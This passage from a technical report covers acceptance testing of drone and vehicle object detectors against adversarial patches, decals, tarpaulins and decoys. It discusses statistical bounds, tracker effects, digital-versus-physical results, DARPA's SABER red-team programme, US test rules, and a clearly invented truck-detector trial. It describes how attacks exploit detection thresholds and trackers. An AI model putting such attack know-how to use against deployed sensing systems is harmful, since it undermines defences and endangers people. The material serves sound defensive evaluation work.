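Here m is the number of observations in each group and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. The trial has three pairs per pose. If r were 0.5, the 21 pairs would carry as much information as 10.5 independent pairs, and the bound would be 25%. Nobody can estimate r from a trial in which every outcome was the same, so it is more cautious to count each pose as one observation, or each vehicle if the claim is about vehicles in general.

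The detector's confidence scores from the same trial show how much a single pose can affect an average. The decal lowered confidence by an average of 0.024, with a 95% interval, calculated over poses, of 0.001 to 0.067. Although the interval excludes zero, most of the drop came from one of the seven poses. Confidence fell by an average of 0.150 in that pose and by no more than 0.0113 in any of the others. Without that pose, the average drop was 0.003. Shrestha and colleagues rightly treat the result as an anomaly.

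Video makes the problem worse because many frames show the same object. The Adelaide trial has 5,783 frames with patterns in them, all of the same three cars. If none of those frames had shown an effect, treating each frame as a separate test would have shown that the success rate was below 0.05%, but treating each car as one test would have shown only that it was below 63%.

To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 independent encounters with no successful attacks, or 93 with one. The tester should fix the number of encounters and the stopping rule beforehand, because someone who keeps adding encounters until the bound looks acceptable will too often conclude wrongly that the rate is below 5%. If the claim covers trucks of other shapes, repainting one truck 59 times is not enough.

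### From frames to tracks

Most systems that watch video use a tracker to link detections over time into one track for each object, rather than treating each frame as a separate decision. The operator sees the track.

Suppose a pattern makes the detector miss a vehicle in 70% of frames. If frames were independent, the chance of missing it in all of ten frames would be 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, and the attack would be nearly useless against a system that needs only one detection. But misses tend to cluster when the patch doesn't change, as tests with stickers on road signs suggested. If the pattern works in every frame of 70% of encounters and in no frame of the rest, the rate per frame is still 70%, but the chance of missing the vehicle in all ten frames rises to 70%.

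Real patterns will usually fall between these two extremes. If half the encounters have good conditions for the attacker, with a 90% miss rate per frame, and half have poor ones, with 50%, the average is again 70%. But the chance of ten misses in a row is 17%, six times the independent figure. A per-frame miss rate of 70% could therefore mean that 3%, 17% or 70% of vehicles got past.

The chance of missing a vehicle also depends on the tracker's settings. To suppress false alarms, a system may require several detections before it reports a vehicle. With a 70% miss rate in each of ten independent frames, requiring three detections instead of one raises the chance of missing the vehicle from 2.8% to 38%.

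It is hard to break an existing track by hiding the object. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough (2019)* considers trackers for self-driving cars that keep a lost object for a set number of frames, for example 60 at 30 frames per second. To be sure of removing the object, an attack has to defeat the detector in all 60. If frames were independent, an attack with a 98% success rate per frame would defeat all 60 only 30% of the time. Attacks on detection alone succeeded up to about 25% of the time before they reached the full run of frames.

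The same work describes an attack that misleads the tracker's prediction instead and needed only two or three consecutive frames on average. A per-frame success rate can therefore understate a threat as well as overstate it, since an attack that fools the detector in three frames out of a hundred would look negligible in most of the tests described so far.

### Averages over range and angle

Suppose an attack works in 95% of encounters at ranges below 30 metres and 1% of those at longer ranges. If a tenth of encounters are below 30 metres, the average success rate is about 10%. Readers who see only that average can't tell that the attack almost always works at short range.

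The rendered decal tests contain a milder case. Against the segmentation model SegFormer-B0, the printable decal succeeded in 12.7% of all views in which the model had found the plain vehicle. In views from nearly overhead, the pooled rate was 26%. In those from below 30 metres, it was 69%.

Such an average also depends on which views the tester chose. Shrestha and colleagues placed the camera on a regular grid of heights and angles, which is reasonable for an experiment but doesn't reflect how long a drone spends at each. For a drone that looks straight down and spends 90% of its time above 50 metres and the rest below 30, their figures give a rate of about 10%. Only the mix of views has changed, not the detector, decal or vehicles, so anyone comparing two studies first has to weight both to the same mix of ranges, preferably measured in pixels across the target.

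The relevant range depends on the encounter. A drone descending from 60 metres to 20 sees the vehicle from every height in between. The vehicle's chance of staying hidden throughout is at most the 3.6% measured above 50 metres, where the decal works worst, however correlated the frames are. If the drone comes over a ridge at 25 metres, the 69% is the relevant figure. Readers can work out both cases if rates are reported by range, but not from a single average.

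### Where digital and physical results agree

Digital and physical tests agree best on broad tendencies. In both, patterns generally become less effective with distance, although the evidence from printed patterns is limited. On the side street in Adelaide, the digital test also roughly predicted the size of the roof patch's effect.

Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches in 540 frames and found that most defences that had worked well in digital tests also worked on the photographs. The exception was PAD, which finds patches and removes them. It did well in the digital tests, but many other defences beat it on the photographs because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them too. A tester who used the digital ranking to pick a single defence could have picked PAD.

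Digital and physical results differ mostly in the size of an attack's effect and in how attacks rank against each other. In the Adelaide car park, the roof patch was far less effective on two cars than in the digital test, and the desert patches, which were at the wrong scale, had no visible effect. The ranking of the Adelaide strips and roof patch reversed between digital and physical tests, as did the ranking of two whole-car camouflage patterns between a simulator and a model car.

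Some apparent disagreements between results may only be noise. The die-cast trial was too small to establish a gap between simulation and reality, and Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing their simulated near-overhead rate from zero would take on the order of 100 usable pairs.

### The search for a conversion factor

The Adelaide trial allows a rough check of whether testers can estimate a physical result by multiplying the digital one by a constant, such as 0.5. For each place and pattern, the table shows the drop in objectness measured outdoors divided by the drop predicted digitally.

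| Place and pattern | Digital fall | Outdoor fall | Outdoor / digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof patch | 71% | 66% to 80% | 0.92 to 1.13 |
| Side street, strips | 81% | 25% and 57% | 0.31 and 0.70 |
| Car park, roof patch | 88% | 25%, 49% and 79% | 0.29, 0.56 and 0.90 |

The values range from 0.29 to 1.13, even though one team tested one detector on only three cars. The two measures average the scores slightly differently, but that cannot plausibly explain so wide a range.

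*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) provides a much larger comparison, using a benchmark built from photographs of 14,651 real road signs. For each sign, it tilts, scales and lights the patch to look as if it were really there. The paper compares this with a simpler method common in earlier work, which pastes a patch onto a clean drawing of a sign and puts the sign at a random place in a photograph. The table shows success rates for a small patch, 10 inches square, and a large one made of two 10 by 20 inch pieces. "Hardened" detectors had been trained on images containing patches.

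| Detector | Small patch, simple test | Small patch, realistic test | Ratio | Large patch, simple test | Large patch, realistic test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 0.54 | 99.6% | 82.0% | 0.82 |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 0.44 | 100.0% | 86.1% | 0.86 |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 0.49 | 96.4% | 83.5% | 0.87 |
| Faster R-CNN, hardened | 43.9% | 5.1% | 0.12 | 98.8% | 53.6% | 0.54 |
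| YOLOF, hardened | 73.4% | 12.7% | 0.17 | 98.9% | 64.3% | 0.65 |
| DINO, hardened | 22.6% | 0.1% | 0.004 | 52.7% | 4.3% | 0.08 |

For small patches on ordinary detectors, halving the success rate from one test would have predicted the rate in the other fairly well. For the hardened detectors, that estimate would have been badly wrong, by a factor of more than 100 for DINO. The order also changed between the tests. When Hingun and colleagues compared types of sign, they found no clear relationship between the success rates in the two tests.

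Both columns are digital, so the ratios do not measure the effect of switching to a printed sticker. The team photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a patch, but used them to check the position and colour of the rendered patches, not to count detections. Each test also used patches computed for it, which may explain part of the difference. The benchmark is still strong evidence against a constant ratio, because the ratio varied so widely even between digital tests. Lighting was a large part of the reason, as leaving out the lighting step raised the success rate by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN.

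The ratio of physical to digital success is likely to vary because an attack succeeds when a score crosses a threshold, and printing, haze and distance affect success only by changing that score. Suppose they add 0.2 back to every score and the detection threshold is 0.5. A pattern that lowered a vehicle's score to 0.1 in the digital test would leave it at 0.3 in the physical test, so the vehicle would stay hidden. A pattern that lowered the score to 0.45 would leave it at 0.65, and the vehicle would be detected. The same physical loss gives a ratio of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The successful attacks on RetinaNet that Shrestha and colleagues illustrate crossed the threshold only narrowly, so a small loss in printing could have undone them.

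None of these studies supports a fixed factor for converting attack rates from one test to another. A tester can measure a ratio for one combination of detector, pattern, camera and range, and it may hold if that combination changes slightly. Applying it to a new detector would be a guess, and the results for the hardened detectors show that the guess could be very wrong.

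## Which results should count towards acceptance

No fixed factor converts a digital result into a physical one, so an authority has to decide which results to count. US practice does not settle this. The rules call for adversarial tests of AI but do not rank them by type, and the programme meant to try adversarial attacks on real military systems does not appear to have published any results.

### The SABER exercises

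SABER, DARPA's red-team programme, measures how attacks affect a whole vehicle or drone, not just a detector's scores. In the call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA seeks four kinds of tools. Physical tools change the scene, for example with printed patterns, and adversarial-AI tools compute the attack. Cyber tools break into the sensors, databases and computers around the model. Electronic-warfare tools disturb the sensors with radio waves or other directed energy. The red team can also combine these tools, for instance by stealing a model's parameters over a network and using them to compute a patch.

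The plan is for two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle heading to a goal. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The red team gets no passwords or model parameters in advance. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the experiments will compare several levels of access, from white-box to almost none, and the attackers will face more than one sensor. A patch that fools a drone's ordinary camera may therefore fail if the thermal camera still detects the target.

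DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

effectiveness = 1 / (a · P + b · T + c · C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to between 0 and 1, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. DARPA wants the score to rise by 40% over each exercise.

A higher score does not necessarily mean a more damaging attack. With equal weights, an attack with P = 0.8, T = 0.5 and C = 0.5 scores 1.67. If the team makes the same attack faster and cheaper, so that T and C fall to 0.2, the score rises by 50% to 2.5, although the drone performs as well as before. An acceptance decision should therefore be based on P, preferably considered separately for each kind of tool. Time and cost are still worth recording because they show how much effort the attack took.

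*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation by the programme's manager, repeats DARPA's statement that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. The presentation dates from 12 March 2025, before any exercise had taken place, so the statement was a reason for starting the programme and not one of its findings. Bastian also said that the department had no test ground for this kind of red team and no proper guidelines for certifying one.

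The contracts came almost a year later. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports awards of $3.9 million to BAE Systems and $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin in February 2026. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a $4 million award in May and is leading work on physical attacks. If the programme's 24 months began in February, the ground exercise would have started around June 2026 and the drone exercise would follow in spring 2027. The lack of public results is weak evidence of how well the attacks are working, since much of the work is secret and DARPA must approve any publication.

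### What US test rules ask for

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the main US rules for testing finished systems that include AI. It requires tests of whether a system can survive enemy action to include "counter-AI techniques", among them evasion. It defines evasion as any deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system into producing inaccurate results. A faint overlay on a video feed, a printed patch and a striped truck would all meet that definition.

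The manual's procedures do not distinguish digital results from physical ones. The closest requirement is that test plans identify which data are real and which are synthetic, but a real photograph with a patch pasted into it does not clearly belong to either group. A programme could apparently meet the evasion requirement with pasted patches alone, although the manual also calls for realistic tests of the whole system. British and NATO authorities may treat the question differently.

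Other parts of the manual would help a careful tester. Test organisations are supposed to have access to the model's architecture and trained parameters, which they need for white-box attacks. They must also withhold some test data from the developer, so that nobody can tune the model to pass.

Two further Department of Defense guidebooks give advice. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that frequent changes to a system make it hard to generalise from any one test. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists adversarial testing among its methods, but it excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so it would not cover a detector that only marks trucks on an operator's screen.

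### Counting the digital worst case

One option is to judge a model by the strongest digital attack anyone can compute against it. The best argument for this is that attackers improve, while the acceptance decision may stand for years. A patch that fails in a trial today is a poor guide to what an enemy will print in three years. Wei and colleagues' camera-tolerant patch, for example, worked even on the phone on which an older patch had always failed.

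The losses in printing may also shrink. DARPA suggests that bidders could develop a glare-resistant material with accurate colours to make patches more resilient. If SABER's contractors can make such a material, other countries' engineers probably can too.

This option could fail almost every candidate, which would give the authority no help in choosing between them. The TNO overlay almost completely disabled a detector, and there is little reason to think that most other undefended detectors would do much better. Limiting the attack to patches of realistic size makes the test more useful, since Hingun and colleagues found large differences between ordinary and hardened detectors with such patches.

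### Counting only attacks that somebody has built

The opposite option is to ignore an attack until somebody has built it and recorded it with a real sensor. Supporters can point out that editing pixels requires access to the image data, which few adversaries have. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that in most demonstrations the researchers could also see inside the model. Another reason not to count such results is DARPA's worry that they may make the department less willing to adopt AI, and rejecting an imperfect detector often leaves the job to a tired person watching several screens.

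However, this option rewards weak testing. A supplier that prints one badly designed patch, flies over it twice and sees no effect would have a perfect record. Even an honest attempt can be a weak test, as the desert trial probably was. Attackers may also have access to the model more often than assumed, because they can capture drones.

### Digital tests to select, physical tests to decide

A third option is to use digital tests to find promising attacks and physical tests to decide whether they matter. This is a form of multi-fidelity testing, which combines many cheap, approximate tests with a few expensive, realistic ones. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis et al., 2024) describes such a process for AI. One coauthor works in the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing.

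The option makes good use of both kinds of test, since a computer can try hundreds of designs overnight and a test range can't. But if the team prints only the design with the highest digital score, it may leave out the one that would have worked best outdoors, as the strips and roof patches in Adelaide showed. It will also exclude anything without a digital score, such as a tarpaulin.

Both problems are easy to fix. The team can print the best designs for each position on or around the vehicle, even if all the highest scores belong to one position. It can also supplement the computed designs with objects that armies have been seen to use. With these changes, the third option is the best basis for acceptance, except where an enemy could access the image feed.

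### Whether digital results are an upper limit

The case for counting digital results often rests on the idea that they show the most an attacker could achieve. DARPA writes that earlier research "gives a large upper bound" on the effectiveness of attacks, and that nobody knows whether they will reach it in practice. Two inequalities show what this would require:

strongest digital attack found ≤ strongest digital attack possible

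strongest physical attack possible ≤ strongest digital attack possible

The first is always true. The second is true only if the digital test allows a change equivalent to every physical attack. Even when both are true, the strongest physical attack may still be stronger than the strongest digital attack the testers *found*, which is the only one they can measure. Their search may have failed, as Shrestha and colleagues' first attack on a transformer did.

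Allowing every possible pixel change would satisfy the second inequality, but it would make the upper limit useless. An attacker who can change every pixel can erase the truck from the image, so the limit would be 100% for every model.

The Adelaide results offer little support for a limit either. On the side street, five of the six outdoor results for the roof patch were higher than the digital average, two of them by less than half a point. An authority therefore couldn't have treated the digital average as the worst that would happen outdoors. The two measures differ slightly, so these results don't prove that the printed patch was stronger.

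The reversed ranking is a separate problem. The strips did no better in print than they did digitally, but a team that had printed only the strips would have underestimated how well a printed pattern could work on that street.

A test that changes pixels in images of real trucks gives no information about how often the detector will mistake an inflatable truck for a real one, or miss Marines hidden under a cardboard box. A low success rate for digital attacks therefore does not limit how often these physical deceptions could succeed.

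### The four combinations of results

A digital test and a physical test of the same system can each succeed or fail from the attacker's point of view.

| Digital attack | Physical attack | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The system has a defect, which developers can study on stored images |
| Works | Fails | The model has a weakness that these testers could not exploit with these objects in these conditions |
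| Fails | Works | The system has a defect that the digital test missed |
| Fails | Fails | These attacks do not work, provided that the testers carried them out properly |

When both the digital and physical attacks work, the authority has enough evidence to act. One physical success is enough to establish a defect if the testers can repeat it. They should fly over the same vehicle again, with the pattern and with a size-matched control. If the detector misses the control on 5% of passes, and each pass is independent, a pattern with no effect would produce three misses in a row about once in 8,000 sets of three passes. However, testers can't tell from three misses on one truck in evening light how many trucks a drone would miss in a month.

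If the digital attack works and the physical one fails, the result supports only a claim limited to what was tested. The desert trial had this result, but its conclusion was too broad. A proper claim would name the attacks, the attackers' access, the time they spent, the ranges, the weather and the number of encounters. For instance, a team might report that two engineers with a copy of the model spent six weeks on four roof patterns, and that none of the patterns hid a truck in 59 encounters at 80 to 120 metres in dry weather. An authority can use that result to approve flights at those heights, but not to approve flights at 30 metres or rule out success by a stronger team.

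The third combination is the easiest to mishandle, because a good digital result may make people suspect a mistake in the physical test. A repeatable physical result should count in full. The car with the vulnerable stop-sign reader is a close example, because the sticker method that fooled it performed poorly against unfamiliar research models.

When both attacks fail, the testers have to show that their attacks could have worked. They can run a second detector, already known to be vulnerable, on the same images and outdoor video. If the printed pattern hides trucks from that detector but not from the candidate, the candidate is probably more resistant to it. If the pattern fools neither, it may have been badly printed or too small, and the testers have learned very little about the candidate.

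### When an attacker can reach the image feed

An attack on the image feed involves no printing, so the digital test is a test of the real attack. Its results should count directly if an enemy can reach the feed, which is for cyber testers to determine. The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) page *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace* states that all of the department's systems must undergo cyber testing during development. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the department has since issued a separate manual for those tests.

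The two groups of testers need to work together. In the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee advising the US Air Force calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, probably most, adversarial attacks, but also recommends that testers attack the AI component. Bastian similarly argues in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testing has concentrated too much on the model and too little on the sensors, data links and other parts around it.

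If the cyber team manages to replace frames between a drone's camera and its computer, the authority should count the overlay's full effect. The obvious repair is to make the computer reject frames that the camera has not digitally signed. If the team fails to get in, that result is also limited by the time and skill it had. The digital finding should stay on file, because a new radio or ground station could open a way in.

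### An invented case: a truck detector for a drone

The following case and all its test results are invented. A defence ministry wants to buy a detector that marks military trucks in video from a small drone. The drone flies at 40 to 120 metres, and an operator checks each marked truck. The ministry wants evidence that a printed pattern would hide fewer than 10% of the trucks that the system would otherwise find.

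In digital screening, a team with full access to the model computes 90 patterns, 30 each for the roof, the sides and the ground beside the truck. The camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, so a 2-metre panel directly below it is 100 pixels wide from 40 metres and 33 pixels wide from 120 metres. The team therefore varies the width of each pattern over that range when computing it. In stored images of 50 trucks, the best ground pattern hides the truck from the model 71% of the time, the best roof pattern 64% and the best side pattern 38%. Random patterns of the same size hide it between 4% and 9% of the time. The team keeps the best two patterns for each position, six in all.

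The rendered range and angle tests do not count towards the pass rule. The team uses them to choose the flight paths on which each pattern is most dangerous. It renders six trucks from five heights, four nadir angles and eight directions under three kinds of light, which gives 2,880 views for each pattern. The roof patterns work only from nearly overhead, and the side patterns work best from oblique angles. Moving the ground patterns sideways by up to 20 centimetres, as soldiers laying them in a hurry might do, reduces their success rate to 12%.

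In a printed pilot trial, each of the six patterns goes through ten encounters. The drone flies the same path over the truck three times per encounter, once with the pattern on the truck, once with a control print and once with neither, in random order. That makes 180 passes. Ten encounters are too few to compare how often the model misses the truck, so the team compares how far its detection scores fall. A side pattern does best, even though the side patterns scored lowest in the on-screen tests, and it goes forward to the main trial.

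The ministry writes down its pass rule for the main trial before the first flight. A detector passes if the pattern hides at most 2 of 61 trucks from it in each of two height bands. For each band, this would show with 95% confidence that the pattern hides fewer than 10% of trucks. A trial of 29 trucks with none hidden would show the same thing with less than half the flying. But a good detector, from which the pattern hides only 2% of trucks, would pass the shorter trial just 56% of the time, compared with 88% for the longer one.

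Each of the 61 encounters in a band uses a different truck, borrowed from transport units at several sites. If the ministry reused only ten trucks, and the correlation between results for the same truck were 0.2, even unlimited flights would provide no more information than 50 independent encounters. The ministry needs about 68 trucks to get 61 usable encounters, because the detector finds only about 90% of trucks when they carry no pattern.

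| Height | Hidden by the pattern | Hidden by the control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 80 m | 9 of 61 | 1 of 61 | Fail |
| 80 to 120 m | 1 of 61 | 0 of 61 | Pass |

In the upper band, the result puts the true rate below about 7.5%. The team still retests the one truck that the detector missed. On three more passes in the same low sun, the detector misses it every time with the pattern and never with the control. The upper band still passes, but the ministry records this repeatable defect as a limit on use and reports it to the developer.

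The team also tests two cheap methods that don't use computed patterns, at 80 to 120 metres and under the same rule. Painted stripes hide 2 of 61 trucks, so the detector passes. Tarpaulins hide 23, so it fails, but analysts watching the same video overlook 20 of those 23. Because the detector is not much worse than the people it would help, the ministry decides not to reject it for this failure. The team then sets out 20 dummy trucks, and the detector reports 16 of them as real. This test has no pass mark, since a good dummy is supposed to look like a truck, but the result means that a report from this detector cannot be the only reason for a strike.

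The ministry accepts the detector for use above 80 metres, with an operator who watches the video as well as the boxes the detector draws. Below 80 metres, operators may use the boxes but may not treat their absence as a sign that no trucks are there. The developer can retrain the model and ask for another trial below 80 metres.

### Retests after a change

The Department of Defense manual requires test strategies to identify measures that testers must re-evaluate because of new sensors, new data or changing threats. Programme managers must also set the criteria that trigger a new test after a system enters service. The manual leaves the details to each programme. For the invented detector, those details might look like this.

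| Change | What the old video can show | New tests |
|---|---|---|
| Different detection threshold | Nearly everything, if the team saved all scores | None, unless the tracker also changes |
| Retrained model | Whether the old prints now work better or worse | New patterns computed against the new model, then a printed trial of the strongest |
| Model compressed to fit a smaller computer | Whether boxes and scores have changed | As for a retrained model if they have |
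| New camera or lens | Very little | Rendered and printed trials at the new image sizes |
| New enemy paint or decoys | Nothing | A printed or painted copy, under the same pass rule for camouflage |

Saving the raw video from the main trial makes several of these retests much quicker. The team can run a retrained model on all 366 passes in an afternoon, but it still has to compute and print new patterns.

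A new camera is the most expensive change, even if the model stays the same. With a lens of twice the focal length, the 2-metre panel would be 67 pixels wide from 120 metres, as it was from 60 metres with the old lens. The detector failed at that size, so the pass above 80 metres would no longer be good evidence, and the ministry should suspend it until a new trial is complete.
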